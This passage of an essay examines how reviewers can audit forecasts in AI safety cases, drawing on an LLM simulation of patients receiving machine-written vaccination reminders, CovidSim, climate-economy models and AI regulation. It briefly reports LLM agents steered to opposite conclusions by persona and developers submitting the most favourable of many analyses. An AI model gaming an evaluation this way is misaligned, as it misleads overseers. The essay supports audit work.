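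Other researchers try to identify the computations a trained network performs, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. One tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular fact from the network's internal activity. A probe on the reminder simulation might detect whether a simulated patient has learned that a machine wrote the message. But the network could contain this information without using it to predict whether the patient gets vaccinated. To find out, the auditor would need to alter the internal activity and see whether the prediction changed.

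*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can wrongly indicate that a world model is sound, and instead searches for sequences of moves that expose errors. Results vary even for board games, where researchers know every rule. The paper cites evidence that the world model in OthelloGPT, a network trained on records of Othello games, is fragmented, but it also cites studies of chess models that found world models consistent with the real game.

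There is no established set of rules for how patients react to a machine. An auditor could check whether the simulation is consistent, for example by describing the same patient's history in two ways and comparing the predictions, but would need data on real patients to check whether its rules are right. A successful probe could still help the reviewer decide what to ask. If the simulation turned out not to represent whether a patient knows about the machine, the developer could not claim that +0.4 already includes patients' reactions to the machine.

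### A model's own explanation

It is much easier to ask the simulated patients why they acted as they did, but an answer such as "I don't trust automated letters" may not reveal the assumption behind the behaviour. Wu and colleagues object to studies that use such answers to show that a simulation reflects real social life, because the model being validated also produces the explanations. Studies cited by Hullman and colleagues found that these explanations may also leave out information that affected the response being explained.

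Li and Ji's theory-based prompt shows how a convincing explanation can mislead. The model wrote down each person's likely values, beliefs and sense of obligation, then used these notes to predict the person's answers. A reviewer could read every step, and the predicted treatment effects were more accurate. But the written reasoning made the simulated people much too consistent. In GPT-4o-mini's simulation, the correlation between belief and action rose to 0.75, compared with 0.11 among real people. A reviewer who checked whether the reasoning made sense would probably have approved it, since it follows a respected theory.

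The reasons simulated patients state can still suggest what to investigate. If 200 of 5,000 simulated patients mention a scam, the developer should find out whether real patients suspect one too, without treating the 4% as an estimate of how many will.

### What each test supports

Each of these tests supports a different claim about the reminders, so a safety case should not use the evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

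| Test | What the developer can claim | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judges find the simulated patients believable | The simulation is suitable for brainstorming about possible reactions | Whether and how often those reactions occur |
| Simulated answers match a survey | The simulation describes what such patients now say | How a message would change what they do |
| The result survives changes of format, wording and model | The result does not depend on the choices tested | Errors that every version shares |
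| Reversing the message reverses the prediction | The prediction responds to the message's content | The size of the effect |
| Blocking a mechanism changes the result | The mechanism operates in the simulation | Whether it operates among patients |
| A probe finds a fact inside the network | The network represents that fact | Whether the prediction uses it, and uses it correctly |
| Predicted effects match past trials | The typical error for similar messages and patients | The error under new conditions |

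Only the comparison with past trials gives the reviewer a number to check against the 1-point limit. The other tests take fewer resources and can rule out a simulation early. For example, if a simulation predicts the same uptake for a message and its opposite, the reviewer can reject it without a trial. Unless someone has independently established the accuracy of simulated effects, Li and Ji would use them only to choose which interventions to test on people. Taillandier and colleagues similarly accept language models for exploring ideas, under certain conditions, but consider precise estimates of a policy's impact unsupported when no explicit model constrains them.

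Suppose the simulation has predicted the effects of 30 independent and similar reminder trials with no error large enough to break the safety claim. By the same calculation as for a run of successful campaigns, the chance of such an error is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. But if people wrote the messages in those trials, the developer would still have to state the assumption that patients will react to a machine's messages in much the same way, so that others can challenge it.

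## Whether explicit models are auditable in practice

Writing an assumption down lets others challenge it, but somebody still has to find, understand and test it before anyone acts on the model. Explicit models of epidemics, public opinion and climate policy have had far more scrutiny than most safety cases will get. Some of that scrutiny came too late to affect decisions, and some identified disagreements that nobody could resolve.

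### CovidSim

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which analysed how Britain could respond to COVID-19. It relied on CovidSim, an agent-based model that simulates individual people, the homes, schools and workplaces where they meet, and the chance that each contact passes on the virus. The model projected about half a million deaths in the UK if the government did nothing. According to the University of Cambridge, many people have cited it as a main reason for the lockdown that soon followed.

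Every assumption in CovidSim is a number or a line of code, but outsiders could not read them at first. In April the team released a cleaned-up version of the code that differed from the program behind the report. In Communications of the ACM, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge listed the complaints that followed. The program had about 15,000 lines with few comments, and readers had to reverse-engineer some assumptions from the code. Critics also claimed that two runs with the same settings and random seeds could give different results. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) quotes software engineers who called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess". Ferguson answered that tidier software would have delayed the report.

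Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then ran the released code and reproduced the report's main findings, with most numbers within 5% of the originals. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* attributes the differences to small changes in the code and population data, and to averaging ten runs where the report had used one. It also quotes John Carmack, a game developer who helped clean up the code, as saying that the bugs were mostly in parts the program wasn't using. Eglen did not review the epidemiology, so his check did not establish whether the report's numbers were right.

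Researchers in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland tested the numbers by varying the model's inputs. They counted 940 parameters, many of which had no role in simulating COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, they selected 60 that might matter, then used trial runs to narrow these to 19. They gave each of the 19 a range in which every value was equally likely, then ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

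Three parameters accounted for roughly half the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before suspected cases isolate. The last two depend on how people respond to a policy, as *q* and *d* do in the reminder formula.

The researchers measured how much the model magnified uncertainty by comparing the ratio of standard deviation to mean for its inputs and its predictions. In the first scenario, this ratio averaged 0.195 for the inputs and 0.61 for predicted deaths, about three times as much. In the second scenario, the ratio for predicted deaths was twice that for the inputs. Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths over 800 days in the first scenario, and the released version of the model predicted 9,500. The researchers' average was almost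 twice the released version's prediction, and their results included a small chance of five or six times as many deaths as in the report.

Even these wide ranges matched the actual death count poorly. The predictions were clearly too low in the first scenario and closer, but still poor, in the second. The researchers inferred that the epidemic had begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. This agreed with *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), in which another team reran CovidSim using data available in March 2020. Ferguson's team had not claimed that their settings would match later deaths. Their main message was that Britain would need several measures at once, and an underestimate of deaths hardly weakens it.

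The study that revealed the most about CovidSim's uncertainty used a method that treats a program as a black box. The method needs only named inputs that an auditor can change, so the code doesn't have to be readable. Many critics, meanwhile, were arguing about the code's comments and programming language. An explicit model can also be partly closed to its own users. *The Effect of Strict State Measures on the Epidemiologic Curve of COVID-19* simulates Jordan's epidemic with GLEAMviz, a program whose algorithm the researchers could not examine, and reports that this limited the sensitivity analysis.

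The parameter study appeared in February 2021, eleven months after Report 9. A smaller model would have been quicker to check. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues that making epidemic models more complex adds uncertain parameters, brings little benefit for policy, and makes the models harder for policymakers to understand.

### Seventy-three teams and one question

CovidSim was one team's model, and another team might have built it differently. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, measured how much such differences can matter. They gave 73 teams the same survey data, covering 31 countries between 1985 and 2016, and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody had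 to produce a striking result.

The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models with usable results. Slightly more than half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams drew 89 conclusions, as some teams drew two. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

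Breznau and colleagues then recorded 166 decisions in the models, such as how to measure support and which data to leave out. They tried to explain the results using the 107 decisions that at least three teams had made. These decisions explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, the researchers' expertise and beliefs explained at most another 1.2%, and about 95% remained unexplained.

The results are not arbitrary, because the organisers checked each team's code, and whatever produced an estimate had to be in the code and data. But a long list of recorded choices, much like the assumptions register a safety case might contain, was almost useless for predicting what the code would produce. Choices can interact, and some were so small that the researchers probably didn't notice making them. A reviewer who gets the register without the code therefore can't tell how much the result depends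 on what the register leaves out.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one, because the data had six measures of policy support and at least two of immigration. He adds that most estimates were close to zero and that much of the variation was between models from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

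Engzell's point about variation within teams is important, but 82% of the variation between teams was also unexplained. His first objection suggests that defining the quantity precisely before anyone estimates it would partly remedy this. The safety claim for the reminders already specifies an outcome, a comparison and a limit. The parameter *d*, the fall in uptake among people who learn that a machine wrote the message, is much vaguer. Two honest teams could disagree about whether to count people who only suspect a machine, and so get different values of *d* from the same records.

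### A disputed number in plain view

In climate economics, everybody can see the assumption that matters most, and they have argued about it for decades. Climate-economy models combine forecasts of growth, emissions, warming and damage to estimate how much it is worth paying to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide. Most of the cost comes now and most of the benefit much later, so the answer depends on the discount rate, which converts future benefits into present values. Economists often calculate it with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

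r = δ + η × g.

Here δ is the yearly rate at which future people's welfare counts for less simply because it comes later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set δ at 0.1% and η at 1. With growth of 1.3%, the discount rate was 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus used about 5.5% in his DICE model, which corresponds to a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%. $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and less than $5 at Nordhaus's. When Nordhaus put Stern's values into DICE, the recommended carbon price rose about tenfold.

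Stern argued that a person's welfare does not matter less because they are born later. His 0.1% rate allows only for the chance that humanity will not survive, about 10% per century. Nordhaus argued that the rate should match the returns people earn and the choices they make. If other investments pay 5.5%, putting the money into them could leave future generations better off than spending it on emission cuts with a lower return.

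Because Stern had published his numbers, Partha Dasgupta could work out what else they implied. In a simple economy where capital earns a return of *R* and technology does not improve, the best share of output to save is

(R − δ) / (η × R).

With Stern's parameter values and a 4% return, people should save 97.5% of everything they produce. Dasgupta considered this absurd and objected mainly to Stern's η. Raising η to 2 cuts the share to about 49%.

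The dispute has narrowed since then. Moritz Drupp and others published a survey of nearly 200 experts in 2018. The median recommended discount rate was 2%, and more than 90% could accept a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. The choice of rate within that range still greatly affects estimates of climate damage. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $120 with a rate of 2.5%, $190 with 2% and $340 with 1.5%.

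No experiment can measure how much future people ought to count, so auditors cannot settle every assumption in an explicit model. The model is still useful because it lets a decision-maker see which value judgement produced the answer and how a different one would change it.

### Assumptions that the data cannot settle

Other assumptions concern facts, but the available data can't settle them either. A climate-economy model needs a damage function, which gives the share of output lost at each level of warming. Martin Weitzman compared a function based on Nordhaus's with a steeper one of his own. At 2.5°C of warming, the two functions give losses of about 1.5% and 1.7% of output, so almost any evidence from mild warming would fit both. At 6°C they give 8% and 50%, and nobody has observed a modern economy at 6°C of warming.

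Economists would say the data do not *identify* the function, because more than one version fits them equally well. In *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), Christopher Sims argued that the large economic models of his time had this problem throughout. Suppose the price of coffee and the quantity sold both change. Demand, supply or both may have shifted, and an economist can't tell which from those two series alone. The economist needs something that affects only one side. A frost, for example, ruins the harvest without changing how much people like coffee, so the economist leaves it out of the demand equation.

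Leaving a variable out in this way restricts the model. Sims called many of these restrictions "incredible", meaning that nobody had good reason to believe them. Modellers had imposed them because they could not estimate their equations otherwise. Expectations make the problem worse, since buyers who hear that a frost is coming may stock up on coffee, and then the frost affects demand too. Sims proposed starting with a model in which every variable can depend on the past values of all the others. Such a model can forecast well, but economists still have to add some restrictions to work out what a new policy would do. The same difficulty applies to a large language model, even though it has no written equations.

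A pilot of the reminders has the same problem if it measures only the total effect. If uptake falls by 5 points among patients who learn about the machine, a total effect of +0.4 points fits two cases equally well: a gain of 0.9 points with 10% of patients learning about it, or a gain of 1.4 points with 20%. If publicity then triples the share who know, the total effect becomes −0.6 points in the first case and −1.6 in the second, and only the second breaks the safety claim. The service could tell the two cases apart by surveying recipients about what they know.

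Sensitivity analysis can't test the effect of variables that a model omits. For example, the reminder formula has no term for patients whose doctors stop mentioning vaccination because they assume the system has already reminded them.

### When the answer looks right

A modeller with many defensible choices can also keep adjusting a model until it gives the answer they want. Robert Pindyck argues that builders of climate-economy models have so much freedom in choosing equations and parameter values that they could obtain almost any result. Even an honest modeller can bias a model toward the answer they want by looking harder for mistakes when they dislike the result.

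Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants read about six education programmes that had all raised test scores. They then analysed invented data from a similar programme, with missing pupil scores coded as 99. Applicants who treated 99 as a real score found a clear positive effect in one version of the data and a clear negative effect in the other, although the true effect was about zero.

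Applicants were almost 20% more likely to spot the mistake when it produced the unexpected negative effect. Similarly, a developer who hopes the reminders work would recheck the code after a result of −4 points, but might accept +0.4 without rechecking it. If the team makes favourable and unfavourable mistakes equally often, more of the favourable ones will remain in the safety case.

Researchers have also argued over whether political views influenced the immigration study. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the study's data and found that teams in favour of immigration reported more positive effects than teams against it. They attributed about two-thirds of the difference to five design choices. They argued that the original study had missed this because it controlled for the design choices through which ideology affects the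 result.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, replied that a coding error had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the finding. Once they corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Breznau and Borjas (2026), who had reported the original finding, answered in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that nothing in the criticism warranted a correction. They also noted that their critics had checked more than ten studies and found fault with every one. Because the data were shared, the critics could trace much of the disagreement to four teams, but the two sides still disagree about what the data show.

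AI agents make it much easier to try different analyses. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and others had LLM agents analyse one dataset and found that the agents' results varied about as much as those of human teams. The researchers could steer the results by changing the language model or its persona, even among methodologically sound analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposite beliefs often reported opposite conclusions from the same data.

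A developer could therefore run a hundred analyses and submit the most favourable, and a reviewer might find nothing wrong with it. But the reviewer can also run a hundred and check whether the developer's result is typical. The reviewer would have to let the agents choose their own methods, because a list prepared in advance can miss decisions that matter. When Bertran and others compared their agents' 1,120 decisions with such a list, about a third were not on it, and at least one of those changed a conclusion.

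### Sensitivity auditing

Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, concluded that varying a model's inputs was not enough. In 2013 he and his colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing, which also examines who built a model, for what purpose, and what they left out. Its seven rules are paraphrased here, each with a question an auditor might ask about the reminders.

| Rule | A question for the developer |
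|---|---|
| Don't use mathematics to impress people | Had you decided to send the messages before you wrote the formula? |
| Hunt for unstated assumptions | Why is there no term for people who never got a message? |
| Check whether anyone has understated the uncertainty in the inputs | What evidence rules out a higher value of *d*? |
| Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do | Which combination of values breaks the claim, and did you publish it? |
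| Be transparent | Can an outsider run the calculation? |
| Do the right sums | Why measure vaccination this winter and not trust in the health service? |
| Explore the assumptions thoroughly | Did you vary them together or one at a time? |

The last rule comes from geometry. Suppose an auditor scales every input to run from −1 to 1, starts at the centre, and varies one input at a time. Every tested point then lies inside a ball that just touches the sides of the box of possible values. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square. With ten inputs, it fills about 0.25% of the box, and with the 19 varied in CovidSim, less than one ten-millionth. The ball leaves out the corners, where several inputs are extreme together and where the reminder claim failed.

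Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres had already criticised Stern's review in 2010, arguing that the sensitivity analysis his team produced in response to critics did not show the review's cost estimates to be robust. The rule about finding sensitive assumptions first addresses such cases, since analysts defending a published number are under pressure to produce results that support it.

The rules don't specify when an auditor has searched long enough for unstated assumptions, so two auditors could reasonably stop at different points. A developer could also answer all seven questions in writing without changing the model. The rules work best when the auditor is independent and can require the developer to rerun the calculation.

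### Whether anyone would have found the same faults in an LLM

Supporters of explicit models can reply that we know about these faults because outsiders had access to the models or data, but some of the faults would also have been found in an implicit model. An auditor can run an LLM simulation twice and compare the results. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) did this with data analysis by language models and found differences even between runs with identical settings. Anyone could also have compared an LLM's forecast of COVID-19 deaths with the actual count. Audits of LLM simulations have found large effects from the format of a persona alone.

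The researchers could trace half or more of the variation in CovidSim's predictions to three parameters because each parameter had a name and a value they could change. An auditor can't vary an LLM's assumptions one by one in this way, so it would have been much harder to find out why the forecast was wrong or uncertain if an LLM had made it.

If an LLM had recommended a carbon price of $100, an auditor would have found the discount rate even harder to examine. The auditor could have asked the LLM how much it is worth paying today to prevent $1,000 of damage in a century, and an answer of $100 would have implied a rate of about 2.3%. But the LLM might not have used that rate to produce the carbon price. Dasgupta also could not have made his objection, because it needs separate values for δ and η.

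This comparison favours explicit models, but it is based on unusually famous ones. Few models get a supercomputer study, a Cambridge code check and attention from a well-known programmer, and we don't know how many faults remain in models that nobody has examined. A formula for vaccination reminders would probably get none of these checks unless someone paid for a review. The formula would be small enough for one person to check in a few days, while a model with 940 parameters is more detailed but loses much of that advantage. In either case, the reviewer needs the code before the health service sends the first message, whereas Report 9's critics got the code only after the lockdown had begun.

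## What regulators and courts ask of a predictive model

A reviewer gets a developer's code before release only if the developer offers it or the law requires it. The rules on predictive models mostly require an explanation of assumptions and some evidence of performance, but do not specify how much of either is enough. None of the rules described here was written specifically for forecasts of how the public will react to an AI system. Regulators and judges developed many of them for other purposes, such as limiting pollution or keeping banks solvent.

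### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". These providers must assess and reduce the risks, and the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do it. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

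In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The Code would not apply to a health service that sends vaccination reminders, though it might apply to the company that supplies its language model. One of the four risks that signatories must always assess is harmful manipulation, which includes the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in large populations. To assess that risk, a provider needs some idea of how people respond to persuasion.

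Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model each systemic risk using "at least state-of-the-art" methods. Jackson and colleagues object that the Code does not define these methods. Its glossary does define "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, but names no method. More usefully, the glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might lead to harm.

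That definition favours explicit models, because a simulation that returns only +0.4 points specifies no pathway. The developer could write one down (for example, patients learn about the machine, distrust the message and skip the appointment) and then use the simulation to estimate how often this happens. The calculation can stay opaque. Under Measure 3.4, the risk estimate can even be a single word such as "moderate".

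The table applies several of the Code's requirements to the reminders. This extends some requirements beyond their scope, because the Code's evaluation standards concern the behaviour of an AI model, not of the public.

| Requirement | For the reminders | Could the LLM simulation meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specify pathways to harm | Describe how news about the machine could lower uptake | Not by itself |
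| Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Estimate the chance of losing more than 1 point | Yes, though the estimate may be poor |
| Show that test results apply outside the test | Document how simulated recipients differ from patients | Only with data on real patients |
| Add a safety margin that allows for the accuracy of similar past assessments | Require a predicted effect well above −1 point | Only if it has a record |
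| State the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail | Say how many people can learn about the machine before the claim fails | Not from the +0.4 alone |

The Code therefore requires both written assumptions and evidence of performance, and leaves much of the detail to the provider. The European Commission can now check the result. Its powers to request information, access models and order recalls took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* adds that the rules become enforceable for existing models in 2027.

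### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. Jackson and colleagues count SB 53 among the frameworks that leave assessment methods largely undefined. A developer could use an explicit model, an LLM simulation or neither.

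The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a cyberattack or help with making a biological weapon. If the reminders led to 35,000 fewer vaccinations, more than 50 people might become seriously ill, but a gradual decline in vaccination is not that kind of incident.

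Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. If auditors only check whether a developer followed its own published procedure, they could approve a forecast that is badly wrong. To judge whether the forecast is credible, they need the evidence behind it.

### American courts and agency models

Courts in the United States have reviewed predictive models for decades, because companies and campaigners can sue when a federal agency bases a rule on one. In 1983 small oil refiners challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) limits on lead in petrol in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, heard by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that handles many such challenges. The court held that an agency may use a predictive model if it explains the model's assumptions and methodology, and that it must give a full analytical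 defence if someone challenges the model. The court affirmed part of EPA's rule and vacated the rest (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983).

Judge Wald's opinion (1983) has a section on EPA's decision to analyse the refineries in aggregate. The reminder simulation raises the same issue. If uptake rose by 1 point among 900,000 recipients and fell by 5 points among the other 100,000, average uptake would still rise by 0.4 points. An agency that published only the average would have to explain why the smaller group did not matter.

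Judges do not usually decide whether a model's predictions are right. In 1983, the Supreme Court held that courts should be especially deferential to an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science. In 2006, the D.C. Circuit upheld pollution limits for coke plants because EPA had used a "reasonable and consistently explained methodology". In a review of challenges to oversimplified models, McGarity and Wagner separate the cases where the agency explained its simplifications from those where it did not.

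Courts still sometimes rule against agencies over their models. In 1994 the D.C. Circuit rejected EPA's use of a general air-pollution model because the agency had not shown that it suited the chemical in question. In 2007 the same court struck down parts of a rule that let truck drivers work longer hours. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had relied on a model of how driving time affects crashes, but the public could not comment on the model's methodology, and the agency left important parts unexplained. That model predicted human behaviour, so the case is closer to the reminders than most disputes about pollution are.

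Suppose an American agency required clinics to use the reminders and justified the rule with the simulated +0.4. It could publish the prompts, the patient profiles, the version of the language model and the method of averaging, which would explain its methodology but not its assumptions about people. If a challenger argued that many recipients would take the message for a scam, an agency with an explicit formula could point to the relevant term and defend its value. An agency with only the simulation could run more tests or cite trials in which similar predictions had been accurate. A court might accept a strong record of accurate predictions as an analytical defence, but these cases involved models with written equations, so they don't settle whether it would.

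### Banks and drug companies

From 2011 to April 2026, American bank supervisors' main guidance on models was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. Banks use models to decide, for example, whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. Under the letter, supervisors expected banks to check whether a model's design was sound, whether it kept working in use, and whether its predictions matched outcomes. They also expected "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent enough to get the model changed.

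SR 11-7 therefore called for both readable assumptions and demonstrated performance, but if a supplier would not reveal a model's code, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models. A bank-style review of the reminder simulation could test it against past campaigns and vary its prompts. The review would have trouble assessing the design of the simulation's assumptions, because nobody wrote them.

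On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with its less demanding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Two other regulators issued the same guidance, which is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards" and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. According to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance also explicitly excludes generative AI. It would then cover a bank that simulated its customers with an older kind of machine learning but not one that used an LLM.

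In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed asking companies for more evidence of an AI model's credibility when the model's risk is higher. The guidance covers models that help show whether a drug is safe, effective or of good quality. A company first states the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the model's risk based on how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.

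For the reminders, this approach would treat the simulation as high-risk if +0.4 were the only evidence, because many people could go unvaccinated if it were wrong. If a large pilot also supported the claim, the decision would depend less on the simulation, and weaker evidence of its accuracy might be enough. Under the draft, a company whose model is not credible enough can add other evidence, test the model more thoroughly, introduce controls, or change the model or its role. The draft calls for a description of the model and its training data, but a model can be acceptable even if nobody can read its assumptions.

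### What an outside reviewer needs to see

Any of these rules can fail if the reviewer sees too little. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The table shows what a reviewer could do with the reminder simulation under each.

| Access | What the reviewer gets | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Reverse the message and see whether the prediction changes |
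| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible word | See how close a simulated patient came to refusing |
| White-box | Full access to the weights and internal activity | Test whether the model uses the fact that a machine wrote the message |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results | Find out how many prompts the developer tried |

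Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can miss failures, give misleading results and reveal little about why a failure happened. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently and examine parts of the model separately. These are good reasons to give auditors more access, but if the model makes a social forecast, they would not find a list of its assumptions about patients even in the weights. Records from outside the model may be more useful. If the developer tried 20 prompts and reported the most favourable result, an auditor with only black-box access would see one prompt and have no reason to suspect the other 19.

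The European Code calls for much more than black-box access. Evaluation teams, including independent external ones, should get access to the model's internal activity and written reasoning where appropriate, and to relevant training data and past test results. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. That might be enough to examine the reminder simulation, but not to compare it with a new trial if vaccination records take two months to arrive. Providers can skip the external evaluation if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

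The report to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 4% of simulated patients in an evaluation suspected a scam, there would be an 82% chance that none of the five samples mentioned one. With 100 samples, that chance would be about 2%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it has little reason to if the first five show no problem.

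### Trade secrets and new versions

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, since anyone who copies a model's weights can use the model without paying for its development. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors work at secure sites, or run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights. The Code requires external evaluators to protect confidential information. These arrangements work for experts chosen by the developer or regulator, but under the Code the public gets at most a summary, from which the provider can remove sensitive commercial information. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Partha Dasgupta could show what Nicholas Stern's climate assumptions implied because Stern had published them, and he could not have done so if only confidential auditors had seen them.

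Courts have disagreed about how much secrecy is acceptable when a model affects individuals. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial score for the risk that a defendant would reoffend, although the company kept the calculation secret. The court required written warnings and did not allow the score to decide the sentence. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim against their school district because they could not check the secret calculations behind their performance scores. Neither case involved a forecast for a whole population, but the Wisconsin decision resembles the FDA's approach, since both accept more opacity when the decision depends less on the model.

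Changes to a model are harder to deal with than secrecy about it. A developer can archive an explicit formula on one page, and a reviewer can rerun it ten years later. An LLM simulation may depend on a rented model that the supplier updates or withdraws. The Code requires providers to keep certain documentation for at least ten years, but a description of a model's architecture is not enough to repeat a simulation. The health service would need a contract that keeps the audited version available, or at least a full log of the simulated answers.

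The Code also lets a provider skip some of the work, including external evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences. This condition makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a model that is worse at hacking is probably less useful to hackers, but it is less suited to public reactions. A new version could score the same on every benchmark but write reminders that sound more automated, so a larger share of recipients would realise that a machine wrote them.

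### What an emergency team wanted

The people who use a simulation may need different things from it than the law requires. Li, Das and Shirado spent 16 months developing a simulation with five members of a university's emergency-preparedness team (*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, 2025). The paper calls them policymakers, but they were university staff who handled planning and communications, not government officials.

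The first version had 100 simulated students react to a lockdown announcement and pass messages to one another. The team considered misinformation an important problem but doubted that this simulation could help, because they had no way to compare it with real emergencies, in which much of the conversation might happen in private channels or abroad. The team and the researchers agreed on the annual graduation ceremony instead, because it happens every year and they could watch how the crowd moved.

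The simulation eventually included about 13,000 people. GPT-4.1 made their decisions and wrote their messages, while written rules controlled how they moved. The team found several omissions by watching the simulation run. One member noticed that everyone walked at the same speed and asked about people with disabilities. Others pointed out that students would look for their families. At the real ceremony in May 2025, the worst congestion was near the family seating. The researchers then added relatives to the simulation.

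When the simulated crowd took about 20 minutes to leave, as the real one does, the team began to trust the simulation enough to test emergencies with it. In a severe-weather scenario, opening one extra exit cut by 23% the time it took for 80% of people to get out, while moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference. The team changed its training for coordinators and its procedures for different emergencies, and sent the proposal for an extra exit to a feasibility review.

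The team wanted outputs they could compare with their own experience and results that could justify changes they had authority to make. They mostly watched recordings and compared scenarios, without adjusting the parameters themselves. They used the simulation for training and planning, not to forecast what would happen in an emergency.

Their standard seems reasonable for that purpose, since even a flawed simulation can prompt a useful discussion about where volunteers should stand, but it would be too weak for a safety case. A match with an ordinary departure is poor evidence about a bomb threat, when fear may change what people do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a real emergency and did not test whether the new procedures made anyone safer. A developer who trusted the reminder simulation about a backlash because it had reproduced last year's uptake would also be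 extrapolating from ordinary behavior to an unusual event. The team's rejected first version, about how people interpret an official message and what they tell each other, was the one most like the reminders.
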